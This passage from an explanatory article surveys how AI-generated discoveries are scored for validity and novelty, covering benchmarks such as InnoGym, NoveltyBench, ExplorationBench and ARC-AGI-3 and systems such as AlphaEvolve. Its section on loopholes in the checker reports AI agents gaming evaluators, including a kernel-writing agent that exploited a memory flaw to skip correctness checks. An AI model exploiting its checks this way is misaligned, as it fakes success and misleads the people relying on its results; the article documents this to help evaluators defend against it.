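An evaluator can reduce the problem by asking experts separate questions. A specialist can say now whether a result is correct and how it differs from earlier work, and leave its importance open. The review form in the shadow evaluation partly did this, which is why the Personas paper could get 3 out of 4 for originality and still be rejected. Looking at disagreement as well as the average also helps. Ratings of 9, 3 and 3 have the same average as three ratings of 5, but the first idea has one strong supporter, whose reasons are worth reading before discarding the idea.

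### Cost, delay and bias

The procedures differ in what they ask of experts and how long they take:

| Procedure | Expert time | Delay | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind peer review | A few hours per reviewer | Months | Chance, shallow checking and selective reporting |
| Shadow evaluation | Days per paper | About a week, plus the review | Preference for the graders' own approach, and prejudice for or against AI |
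| Rating of ideas | About 15 minutes for five ideas | Minutes per scientist, but longer to organize a survey | Preference for probable and familiar ideas |
| Judging after execution | More than 100 hours per idea, plus the review | Months | Differences in skill and effort between the people who carry out the ideas |

The 6,749 scientists in the survey spent about 1,700 hours, or roughly four minutes for each set of ratings. The 43 researchers in the execution study spent more than 4,300 hours, so scientists could have rated about 1,500 ideas in the time it took to test one. A developer can reasonably use ratings to remove obviously unworkable ideas from a long list, but a claim that an AI system has better ideas than scientists has to be tested by carrying the ideas out.

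Shadow evaluation is most useful for finding out why an agent fails, because the graders know the question well enough to explain what went wrong. It requires unpublished papers whose authors are willing to spend days on the review. Once the original paper is public, its question can no longer be used to test agents with internet access or models trained after that.

Combining the procedures saves money, but errors in one can carry over into the next. Suppose a laboratory has scientists rate 500 AI-generated ideas and then tests only the 20 with the highest ratings. It would learn which of those 20 work, but not whether the scientists had rejected a better idea. Testing 15 of the top ideas and five chosen at random from the rest would give it some chance of finding out. Five random ideas would rarely include a breakthrough, but over several rounds the laboratory could see whether low-rated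 ideas fail as often as its experts expect.

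## Rewarding solutions that are both valid and new

For some problems, such as packing rectangles into bins, a program can check whether a solution is valid without an expert or a known best answer, even if the method that produced it is new. To reward originality as well, a scorer also needs to measure how much the solution differs from what people already knew.

This approach has led to some of the best-documented discoveries by AI systems. These discoveries are due mostly to the checkers, because the measures of novelty are much less reliable.

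### Performance gain and novelty

Zhang and colleagues measure both qualities in *InnoGym*. A checker gives each solution $s$ a verdict $C(s)$, which is 1 if the solution runs and obeys the task's constraints and 0 if it doesn't. The solution's performance is $V(s) = C(s) \cdot R(s)$, where $R(s)$ is how well it meets the task's goal. Its performance gain $G$ and novelty $N$ are

$$G(s) = V(s) - V^*_{\text{known}}, \qquad N(s) = C(s) \cdot \min_{h \in S_{\text{known}}} D(s, h)$$

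Here $S_{\text{known}}$ is the set of known solutions, $V^*_{\text{known}}$ is the best performance among them, and $D$ is the distance between two methods on a scale from 0 to 100. Because novelty is the distance to the closest known solution, a solution that differs from four known methods but copies a fifth gets a novelty score of zero.

Imagine a delivery-scheduling task with two known methods, which score 80 and 70. Four new solutions arrive:

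| Invented solution | Performance | Distances to the known methods | Gain | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better but similar | 84 | 10 and 45 | +4 | 10 |
| Equal but different | 80 | 70 and 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Different but much worse | 30 | 90 and 75 | −50 | 75 |
| Different but invalid | 0 | 85 and 95 | −80 | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues would call the first a performance innovation, the second a conceptual innovation and the third an unsuccessful exploration. They would call a solution with high gain and high novelty a breakthrough. They set no numerical cutoffs, so someone still has to decide whether a gain of 4 is high.

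*InnoGym* reports the two scores separately, but reinforcement learning needs a single reward, and the obvious ways to combine the scores have flaws. Adding them gives 14, 60, 25 and −80, so the much worse solution beats the better one, and a model trained on the sum could score well by producing strange solutions. Multiplying them, as Simonton recommends for novelty and usefulness, gives 40, 0, −3,750 and 0. Simonton's usefulness runs from 0 to 1, but a gain is zero for any solution that only matches the record, so the equally good new method earns no more than the invalid one.

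A trainer could instead reward novelty only in solutions that reach, say, 95% of the best known performance. That would exclude the third solution, but also the rough first version of a method that might eventually beat the others.

### How agents did on InnoGym

Zhang and colleagues took their 18 tasks from machine-learning competitions, engineering contests and classic mathematical problems. On the ten that were easiest to run, they tested three agent frameworks, the software that lets a model write and run code, all with the model DeepSeek-V3.1. Each framework had three attempts at each task, with up to 12 hours per attempt, and its best valid result counted.

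No agent matched the best human solution on any task, and on two tasks none produced a valid submission. The framework CodeAct came closest on a problem of packing circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Its total was within 0.008 of the best known, 2.635, and its solution had a novelty score of 25. CodeAct also produced the most novel solution, a program for classifying images of cells, with a novelty score of 83. But the program's performance was about 0.1, compared with 99.8 for the best known solution. Performance that low suggests a bug rather than an original idea, and a broken program may well get a high novelty score because it differs from working ones.

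When the researchers told one framework to be innovative, its performance fell on all three tasks they tried. Its novelty rose on two of the tasks and fell from 71 to 50 on the third.

The models are out of date, but the novelty score's weaknesses don't depend on them. To compute the distance between two solutions, an AI agent summarizes each in prose and pseudocode, and GPT-5 rates how much the summaries differ on each of six aspects, from 0 to 4. Ratings of 1, 0, 2, 1, 0 and 2 total 6 out of 24, which gives a distance of 25. The distance therefore depends on a language model's judgment, and Sternlicht and colleagues found that one sentence in a prompt can reverse many such judgments about novelty.

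Zhang and colleagues tested the distance on two sets of 50 program pairs. It averaged 1.0 for pairs that differed only in superficial ways, such as variable names, and 9.8 for pairs with different algorithms or implementations. It also matched graduate students' judgments of which of two programs was more novel in six of eight cases, and specialists' judgments of research methods in all three cases. Eleven cases are very few, though, and in one of them GPT-5 put two methods at almost the same distance from a third (50 and 54), while the specialist gave 42 and 67.

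The set of known solutions is also small, with two to five for each of the ten tasks. An agent that used an old textbook method missing from the set could get a high novelty score.

### Searching for novelty alone

Researchers rewarded novelty in computer programs well before language models could write them. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) rewarded novelty alone, ignoring performance. They evolved small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. In this kind of evolution, a computer keeps a population of networks, makes altered copies of those that score best, and repeats the process.

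The conventional score was how close the robot finished to the exit. In the harder of two mazes, this score led the networks into dead ends, because a robot stuck just behind the exit wall scored better than one that had started along the long route around it. Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, scored each robot on how far its final position was from where others had finished:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

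$\mu_i$ is the $i$th nearest behavior to $x$ among the current population and an archive of behaviors that were novel when they appeared. With $k = 3$ and nearest distances of 2, 4 and 9, the novelty is 5. *InnoGym* takes the smallest distance, which would give 2.

Once robots have finished in every dead end, stopping there again scores low, so the search spreads into unexplored corridors. In 39 of 40 runs on the harder maze, novelty search found a robot that reached the exit. Searching with the conventional score succeeded in three runs, and choosing networks at random succeeded in four. In the easier maze, both scores always led to a solution, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials.

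Novelty search suits a maze because a robot can stop in only a limited number of places. Lehman and Stanley also measured novelty by the robot's final position, which determines whether it has reached the exit. Research has no such limits, so an agent could write different but worthless papers forever. Even in the maze, someone had to check each robot's position against the exit to know when to end the search.

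MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe, uses performance and difference without adding or multiplying them. The user picks a measure of performance and a few features of interest. For robot designs, these might be speed, height and weight. The algorithm divides height and weight into ranges to make a grid, then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random and alter the design in it.
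2. Measure the new design's speed, height and weight.
3. Find the cell for its height and weight.
4. Put the new design there if the cell is empty or the new design is faster than the current occupant.

In MAP-Elites, a tall, heavy robot that moves at 2 km/h keeps its place until a faster tall, heavy robot appears, even if a short, light one can move at 8 km/h. Later changes to the slow robot may lead to the fastest design of all. MAP-Elites can therefore keep a poor but unusual solution, like the third in the delivery example, without ranking it above a better one.

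But the grid preserves only the differences that the user chose to measure. A robot that rolls and a robot that walks would compete for the same cell if they had the same height and weight.

### Counting different answers

A benchmark can also score a collection of solutions, like the one MAP-Elites produces. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 language models for ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts, such as requests for a riddle or a car recommendation. A small model sorted the answers into groups. Two answers belonged to the same group if a user who had seen one would gain little from the other, so a story retold with different names didn't count as new.

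The first score, distinct$_k$, is the number of groups among $k$ answers. The second includes quality:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{new}_1 u_1 + p\,\text{new}_2 u_2 + \dots + p^{k-1}\,\text{new}_k u_k}{1 + p + \dots + p^{k-1}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$th answer from 1 to 10, and new$_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The "patience" $p$, which the researchers set to 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer after each one. Suppose a model gives three answers with qualities of 8, 7 and 6. The utility is 7.1 if all three are in different groups, 4.9 if only the second is a repeat, and 3.3 if all three are in the same group.

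Claude 3 Opus averaged 2.0 distinct answers out of ten, and GPT-4o averaged 2.9. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, averaged 6.7, but many of its answers were poor, and its utility of 2.8 was below GPT-4o's 3.3. Google's Gemma 2 2B, also very small, had the best utility at 4.6. All of these models are old. They also weren't shown their previous answers, and their answers varied more when they were shown them and asked for something different. The grouping of answers is rough too, since the small model that did it matched human judgments on only 79% of 100 test pairs.

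For a problem with a checker, an evaluator could count the distinct valid solutions instead of rating their quality. This would show whether an agent has several methods or has found the same one ten times, but not whether any of them is new to the world, since ten different textbook proofs of the Pythagorean theorem would get full marks.

### Surprise as a reward

A discovery can also count as new if it contradicts what someone expected. In *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025), an agent receives a dataset but no research question. It proposes hypotheses, tests them with code, and earns a reward for results that change a language model's beliefs.

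To measure those beliefs, the researchers ask GPT-4o 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, then ask it 30 more times with the experimental result in view. If $n$ is the number of answers in each round, and the model says "true" $k_1$ times before the result and $k_2$ times after it, its average belief is

$$\text{before: } \frac{1 + k_1}{2 + n} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \frac{1 + k_1 + k_2}{2 + 2n}$$

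The second formula includes the first round's answers so that the evidence adds to the earlier belief instead of replacing it. With 24 "true" answers before the evidence and 3 after, the belief falls from 25/32 (0.78) to 28/62 (0.45).

These averages come from two probability distributions, $P(\theta)$ before the result and $P(\theta \mid \text{result})$ after it, where $\theta$ is the chance that the hypothesis holds. *Bayesian surprise* is a standard measure of how far the second has moved from the first, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

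$$\text{surprise} = D_{KL}\big(P(\theta \mid \text{result}) \,\|\, P(\theta)\big)$$

At first, the agent earned a reward only if the average belief crossed 0.5, so a fall from 0.78 to 0.45 was rewarded but a fall to 0.55 was not. In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues replaced this rule with a reward that grows with the change in average belief, so the smaller fall would now earn some reward too.

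The agent tried 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets, from fields such as biology and economics. Its search method found 5–29% more surprises than the alternatives. People with graduate degrees in science or engineering then judged findings from four datasets. They were surprised by 67% of the findings that the agent had reached through Bayesian surprise, compared with 11% when the reward came from asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising.

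The same people found the results no more interesting or useful than those from the other rewards. Interest ratings averaged 0.73 with Bayesian surprise and 0.73 to 0.76 with the others, while usefulness ratings averaged 0.79 with Bayesian surprise and 0.78 to 0.80 with the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Another possibility is that many surprising facts about a dataset aren't worth knowing.

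Measuring surprise against a model's beliefs has two other problems. A result may be surprising to GPT-4o but familiar to specialists, and some of the most surprising results are mistakes. If an agent tests 500 false hypotheses and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, about 25 will appear to be true. Two annotators judged 98% of a sample of experiments from one dataset to be valid and correctly programmed, but even a correct test can give a false positive by chance.

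### Distance from the published literature

To check whether an idea is new to science, a scorer has to compare it with millions of papers. The usual shortcut is an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scorer can then treat papers as points in space and measure the distance between them.

Raw distances aren't comparable across fields, because some fields are more crowded than others. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, correct for this with Relative Neighbor Density (RND). They compute an idea's average distance to its 50 nearest papers, then do the same for each of the idea's 100 nearest papers. The score is

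$$\text{RND} = 100 \times \frac{\text{neighboring papers whose average distance is no larger than the idea's}}{\text{all neighboring papers}}$$

If an idea's average distance is 0.30, and 82 of its 100 neighbors have averages of 0.30 or less, the idea scores 82, which means it lies in a sparser area than most of the work around it.

The researchers measured how often each method scored a novel paper above a non-novel one, where guessing would give 50%. RND was right 82% of the time for computer science, 77% for medicine, and 80% for a set that mixed the fields. Scoring papers by their average distance to the five nearest papers did slightly better in computer science, at 86%, but dropped to 36% on the mixed set.

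These figures depend on odd labels. The "novel" papers were recent ones from leading venues, and the "non-novel" ones were older papers with many citations. But the older papers were novel when they came out, and their areas are crowded now because so many people followed them. The test shows that RND can tell a recent paper from a famous old one, but not that it can tell an original idea from a derivative one written the same week, which is what a developer comparing idea generators needs. In the mixed set, every novel paper came from medicine and every non-novel one from computer science, so differences between the fields could have influenced the result.

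Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid labels by changing the body of earlier work and watching what happens to a paper's score. They start from three principles, or axioms. A paper's novelty should fall when its content appears in the earlier work, rise when the earlier work becomes less relevant, and fall when the comparison moves to later work. They applied these tests to ten systems, using papers from ten areas of AI research. The table gives the share of papers whose score moved in the right direction for four of the systems:

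| Change to the comparison papers | Distance to nearest paper | RND | AI Scientist judge | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 99% | 70% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase of it | 99% | 97% | 73% | 26% |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims among other papers | 66% | 53% | 50% | 24% |
| Switch to papers from a distant field | 100% | 99% | 89% | 29% |
| Switch from the newest earlier papers to later ones | 42% | 36% | 40% | 17% |

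The first two systems use embeddings, and the other two use language models. A score that doesn't change counts as a failure. This explains most of RAG-Novelty's low figures, because it rates papers from 1 to 10 and often gives a paper the same rating whatever that paper is compared with. Embeddings catch copies and paraphrases almost perfectly but do poorly when the overlap is spread across several papers, as it often is in real research.

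The researchers also collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming a specific earlier work. Adding that work to the comparison lowered the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases. In the rest, another paper was already closer, so the score stayed the same. *InnoGym*'s formula would likewise ignore an added work if another was already closer. This is a weakness when embeddings place a paper on the same topic closer than the one that had the idea first. Otherwise it is defensible, because the closer paper should already have lowered the score.

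RAG-Novelty shows why it is risky to test such systems against reviewers' ratings. Its scores correlated at 0.69 with reviewers' ratings of technical novelty, far better than any other system's. Liu and Zhai then replaced its summary of related work with one from a random other paper, and the correlation barely changed, at 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation almost disappeared. The system had apparently been using the abstract to judge how good the paper was.

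OpenNovelty, which uses a language model to compare each contribution with earlier work and cite its evidence, did better. It traced every exact copy, at least 96% of paraphrases and 76–78% of scattered claims to their sources, with no false alarms on 99 unaltered cases. That test covered only two research areas. All the comparisons in the benchmark involved a few thousand papers at most, so finding the right one was much easier than it would be in the whole literature.

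### AlphaEvolve

Checkers are most impressive in mathematics. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaEvolve 67 problems, most of which involve finding an object with some extreme property. A typical one is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming any triangles or four-sided loops. A checker can count the lines and look for forbidden shapes even when the best answer is unknown.

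A person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and scores the result. A language model then writes variations on some of the better programs, the evaluator scores them, and the best join the population for the next round. In most of these experiments, each program searched for an object instead of describing one directly. It had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One compute-intensive call to a language model could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

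AlphaEvolve does not reward novelty itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs, using MAP-Elites or separate populations called islands, but the evaluator's score decides which results count. Variety helps the search avoid dead ends. Georgiev and colleagues found that mixing in a cheaper, weaker model sometimes worked better than using the best model alone, possibly because the weaker model's suggestions were more varied.

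Tested on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. For a few dollars, a cheap model beat the published record on one inequality. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same type, reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's models.

Some of the results led to further mathematics. For a problem about the smallest sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and another Google system, Deep Think, proved that it worked. A third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. On a related problem, AlphaEvolve's construction inspired a new paper by the mathematician Terence Tao, one of Georgiev's coauthors. The evaluator's score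 did not indicate that this construction would be more fruitful than the others.

Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours at most to set up a typical problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would steer it toward valid solutions. The difference is probably due to how precisely the problems were stated at the start. Mathematicians can often write down exactly what counts as a solution, but other scientists may not notice that they left out a constraint until the system returns a useless result.

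### Problems that nobody has solved

Novelty is simpler to measure on an unsolved problem because any valid solution is new. *InnoGym*'s formula therefore sets the novelty of a first solution to infinity. The answer also can't have leaked into a model's training data.

UQ, a benchmark by Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), consists of 500 unanswered questions from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Most of the questions have no automatic checker, so AI models screen the responses and people examine those that pass. The best model at the time passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and some of the answers that passed were still wrong. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* (2026) is stricter because it includes only unsolved mathematical problems for which a program can verify a proposed solution, which excludes many important conjectures.

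A proof in Lean removes that restriction, because a computer can check it whatever the problem is about. This check is stronger evidence that a result is correct than any rubric or panel of judges could provide. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about waves that implies other central conjectures in analysis. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the Lean version followed a day after the proof.

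People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means the same thing as the original conjecture. For a famous problem, many specialists will check this, and they would also know if someone had already solved it. An obscure problem gets less scrutiny of both its translation and its novelty. A correct proof may also teach mathematicians little, which is one reason 25 Fields medalists objected in September 2026 to treating famous problems as a benchmark.

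### Loopholes in the checker

A search that runs for thousands of rounds is good at finding gaps in the program that checks its solutions. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced an agent that wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia chips, and said that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. The company's checker timed each kernel and compared its output with the correct result. Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a reported 150-fold speedup was about three times slower than the original. Sakana acknowledged that its agent had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

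A reward for novelty makes this problem worse. Under *InnoGym*'s definitions, a kernel that cheats would count as a breakthrough, because it passes the checker, appears to beat every known solution and works unlike any of them.

AlphaEvolve, too, was extremely good at finding exploits in the team's checking code, Tao wrote in a November 2025 blog post. These included degenerate solutions and overly lenient scoring of approximate ones. Exact arithmetic closes some of these gaps. It also helps to use a second checker that the agent never sees during the search, and to have a specialist examine any result that beats the record by an implausible margin. Mathematicians have an advantage because they can inspect the final object without trusting the program that found it. Lean is much harder to exploit than an ordinary evaluator, but an error in the formal statement can still make the problem easier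 than intended.

### Old answers that look new

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problems came from a website run by Thomas Bloom, who objected that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, and Weil deleted the post. The search was useful because mathematicians had lost track of those papers, but the model hadn't solved the problems itself.

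The mistake came from an incomplete list of what was already known, and no checker could have caught it because the solutions were valid. *InnoGym*'s scores have the same weakness, and they rely on only a handful of known solutions, a much shorter list than Bloom's.

The source of an idea can be hard to find even for people who look for it. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to search for the origins of 50 research proposals and papers written by AI systems. The experts found that 24% paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from earlier work, usually without credit. Automatic plagiarism detectors did poorly on these cases. Embeddings caught nearly all the paraphrases in Liu and Zhai's tests, but those tests paraphrased whole papers and always included the original in the comparison. Reviewers who aren't looking for a source may do no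 better than the detectors, and the borrowing they miss could have raised the novelty scores of AI ideas in studies such as Si, Yang and Hashimoto's.

Finding a solution in an earlier source lowers its novelty score, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the solution is new. A developer who claims a result is new should therefore say where people searched and for how long. Specialist searches are expensive, so it makes sense to reserve them for results that have already passed the checker.

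### Questions without a checker

Zhang and colleagues narrowed 197 competition tasks and classic problems to 18. They dropped tasks that lacked data, a working evaluator or a reference solution, along with some that were too expensive to run or too similar to others. Organizers had already prepared these problems for scoring, and most research questions, which lack that preparation, would fail this screening much earlier.

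Even a precise question may not suit this kind of search. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve does best when small improvements in a solution produce small improvements in its score. Scoring a conjecture only as proved or unproved doesn't show which failed attempt came closest, and a drug trial takes years to produce a result.

For other questions, a checker can test only part of what matters. In the fusion problem from *EurekaBench*, a program can compare an explanation's predictions with held-out simulations, but it can't test whether the explanation would help a physicist understand a different reactor.

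## Scoring discovery and insight in simulated environments

An evaluator who writes a small world as a computer program knows every rule in it. The agent has to discover the rules by experiment, and another program can check whether it succeeded. A physicist's account of a real reactor can't be graded against an answer key in this way, because nobody can look up the reactor's true laws.

When an agent has to discover a hidden rule in a simulated environment, graders can check its answer as easily as they could against a published result. The agent also cannot have memorized the rule, any more than it could the answer to an open question. However, an agent that explores an artificial world well may not do as well in the real one.

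### Two worlds with a misleading manual

*ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) contains two worlds of this kind. AlienCode is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules, and AlienLogic is a system of formal proof with 24. Each comes with a manual that describes the usual rules and is wrong wherever the researchers changed one. AlienCode combines every whole number in a program with 27, bit by bit, so EMIT(100) prints 127. Its PLUCK instruction, which picks an item from a list, counts positions from one, not from zero as the manual states. The researchers left some rules unchanged, so an agent can't assume that the manual is always wrong.

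An agent first reads the manual and some worked examples. It then explores for four rounds, writing programs or proofs it chooses and observing the results. In AlienCode it can run up to 48 of these tests, called *probes*. After each round, the researchers copy the conversation, switch off the copy's tools, and have it list the rules it believes hold and answer 70 new tasks three times each. They then discard the copy, so the agent learns nothing from these tasks. An interpreter or proof-checker grades every answer. Some AlienLogic tasks present a statement that has no proof, and the agent gets credit only if it declines to prove it.

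The researchers ran each of ten systems three times in each world and ranked the systems by their best run. The "before" column gives the best run's score after the worked examples but before any exploration.

| System | AlienCode: before | Best run | Average of three | Worst run | AlienLogic: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.8% | 89.0% | 73.5% | 49.0% | 79.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.0% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 73.8% | 76.7% |
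| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.4% | 79.0% | 39.7% | 6.2% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 79.0% | 38.7% | 5.7% | 74.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 4.8% | 69.0% | 53.2% | 37.1% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4% | 65.7% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 77.6% |
| Hy4 preview | 0.5% | 63.3% | 30.2% | 1.4% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.4% | 59.5% | 46.3% | 23.3% | 73.8% |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 2.4% | 40.0% | 24.8% | 4.8% | 69.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 12.9% | 7.3% | 2.4% | 75.2% |

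Memory was almost useless in AlienCode, where no run scored above 15.7% before exploring. Extra thinking didn't help either. Systems given the same number of turns but no results from the world scored between 0.5% and 11.0%. Scores before exploring were higher in AlienLogic, between 33.8% and 51.9%, because ordinary logic still solves some of the tasks.

Ranking the systems by their best run hides how unreliable some of them are. Kimi K3's runs ranged from 5.7% to 79.0%, while Qwen3.8-Max's stayed between 61.4% and 65.7%. Kimi K3 ties for third by its best run but is seventh by its average. A laboratory that could make only one attempt would probably do better with Qwen3.8-Max.

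### Does it matter who chooses the experiments?

To find out, the researchers replayed the probes from each system's best run, so the system saw the same evidence without choosing what to test. The median AlienCode score fell from 67.4% to 41.2%. With a fixed series of random probes, it was 5.7%. The researchers conclude that exploration works best when a system designs its own experiments.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the 67.4% is the median of ten best-of-three scores, while each replay was a single attempt. The median of the systems' three-run averages is 43.0%, barely above the replay's figure. The replay, however, benefited from using the probes from the best run. In AlienLogic, choosing the probes made no difference. The gap between well-chosen and random probes is much more convincing because both conditions involved one attempt.

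### Finding a rule and using it

PLUCK's shifted count and a similar shift in CARVE, which cuts out part of a list, affect 51 of the 70 AlienCode tasks. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol exposed both shifts with a single probe, and its score rose from 11.0% to 81.9% in that round. The AlienCode score depends heavily on whether an agent notices these two off-by-one changes, and an agent could find many of the other hidden rules and still score poorly.

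Finding a rule also didn't guarantee using it well. Agents that had correctly listed every rule a task required solved it 73.4% of the time. Agents that had stated a required rule incorrectly still solved the task 34.6% of the time, so the list doesn't fully show what an agent can do.

The researchers also gave systems the complete rules at the start. In AlienLogic, this raised every system to at least 95.7%, above any score from exploration. In AlienCode, however, seven of the ten systems scored higher in their best exploration run than when they were given the rules, and five scored higher on average. Exploring AlienCode apparently gave them practice as well as information.

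### When further exploration lowers the score

Six of the 30 AlienCode runs ended at least 3 points below an earlier score, as did one of the 30 AlienLogic runs. Other runs fell and then partly recovered. In its best AlienLogic run, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 61.4% after one round, dropped to 54.3% after the second and finished at 59.5%.

A 3-point drop in AlienCode may be chance, because scores had a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points when a system answered the same tasks repeatedly without exploring further. In AlienLogic the standard deviation was at most 2.9 points, which makes Gemini's 7-point fall harder to attribute to chance. Agents sometimes dropped a correct rule from their list in a later round, although their accuracy on tasks that needed the rule rose slightly on average.

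An evaluator who tested only at the end would miss these reversals. But the simulated worlds are also easier to experiment in than the real world, because each probe gives the same result every time and costs almost nothing, while a chemist's experiment may be noisy, expensive or impossible to repeat. The researchers say their results concern invented, checkable worlds and don't show whether a system can do real science.

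### Games without instructions

*ExplorationBench* hides the rules but gives the agent clear tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also hides the goal. It has 135 small games, played on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

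The designers tried to make each game different. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts. They kept a game only if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished. So the claim that humans can solve all the games doesn't mean that a typical person can.

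An agent earns credit for using few actions. If a reasonably good human player needed $h$ actions for level $l$, and the agent needed $a$, the scores for that level and for a five-level game are roughly

$$S_l = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2, \qquad E = \frac{1S_1 + 2S_2 + 3S_3 + 4S_4 + 5S_5}{15}$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. An agent that finishes three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10%.

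In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models tested, at 0.50%. An agent that finished only the easy first level of every game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%. The models evidently failed at almost everything, or took several times as many actions as people on the little they completed.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It recorded each game's mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand.

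In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, again with the adapted setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it scored 70.3% with the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 80% with the standard setup.

### Did the model earn the score?

The headline *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result to the harness, the software surrounding the model. The ARC Prize Foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses when it launched the benchmark, because people can build their own solutions into them. A harness that researchers had tuned to a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

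However, ARC Prize says the adapted setup adds memory and no advice about the games. People playing the games could remember what they had tried, so it seems fair to let a model do so. The standard setup is still better for comparing companies' models, since each company's adapter works differently. The two scores measure different things, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the benchmark saturated based on the higher one.

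A more serious doubt is whether the games were still unfamiliar to the models. ARC Prize suspected that models had trained on data from its earlier, non-interactive puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the number-to-color code from those puzzles without being told it. ARC Prize keeps most of the new games private and makes them unlike the public ones, so a model can't easily memorize them. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. We can't tell from the scores alone whether a model is good at exploring in general or has practiced this kind of game.

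In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive but expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

### Withholding a real discovery

Invented rules can also be too arbitrary to reveal much about science. PLUCK counts from one for no deeper reason, and knowing that it does explains nothing outside AlienCode. Demis Hassabis, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, has proposed withholding a real discovery instead. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that the test would involve training a model only on what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

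Much of the raw material existed by 1911. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Newton's theory didn't fully account for Mercury's orbit. The orbit's long axis slowly rotates, and it turned about 43 arcseconds per century too far (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives the extra rotation per orbit as

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi G M}{c^2 a (1-e^2)}$$

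where $G$ is the gravitational constant, $M$ the Sun's mass, $c$ the speed of light, $a$ half the length of the orbit and $e$ a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, which gives the missing 43.

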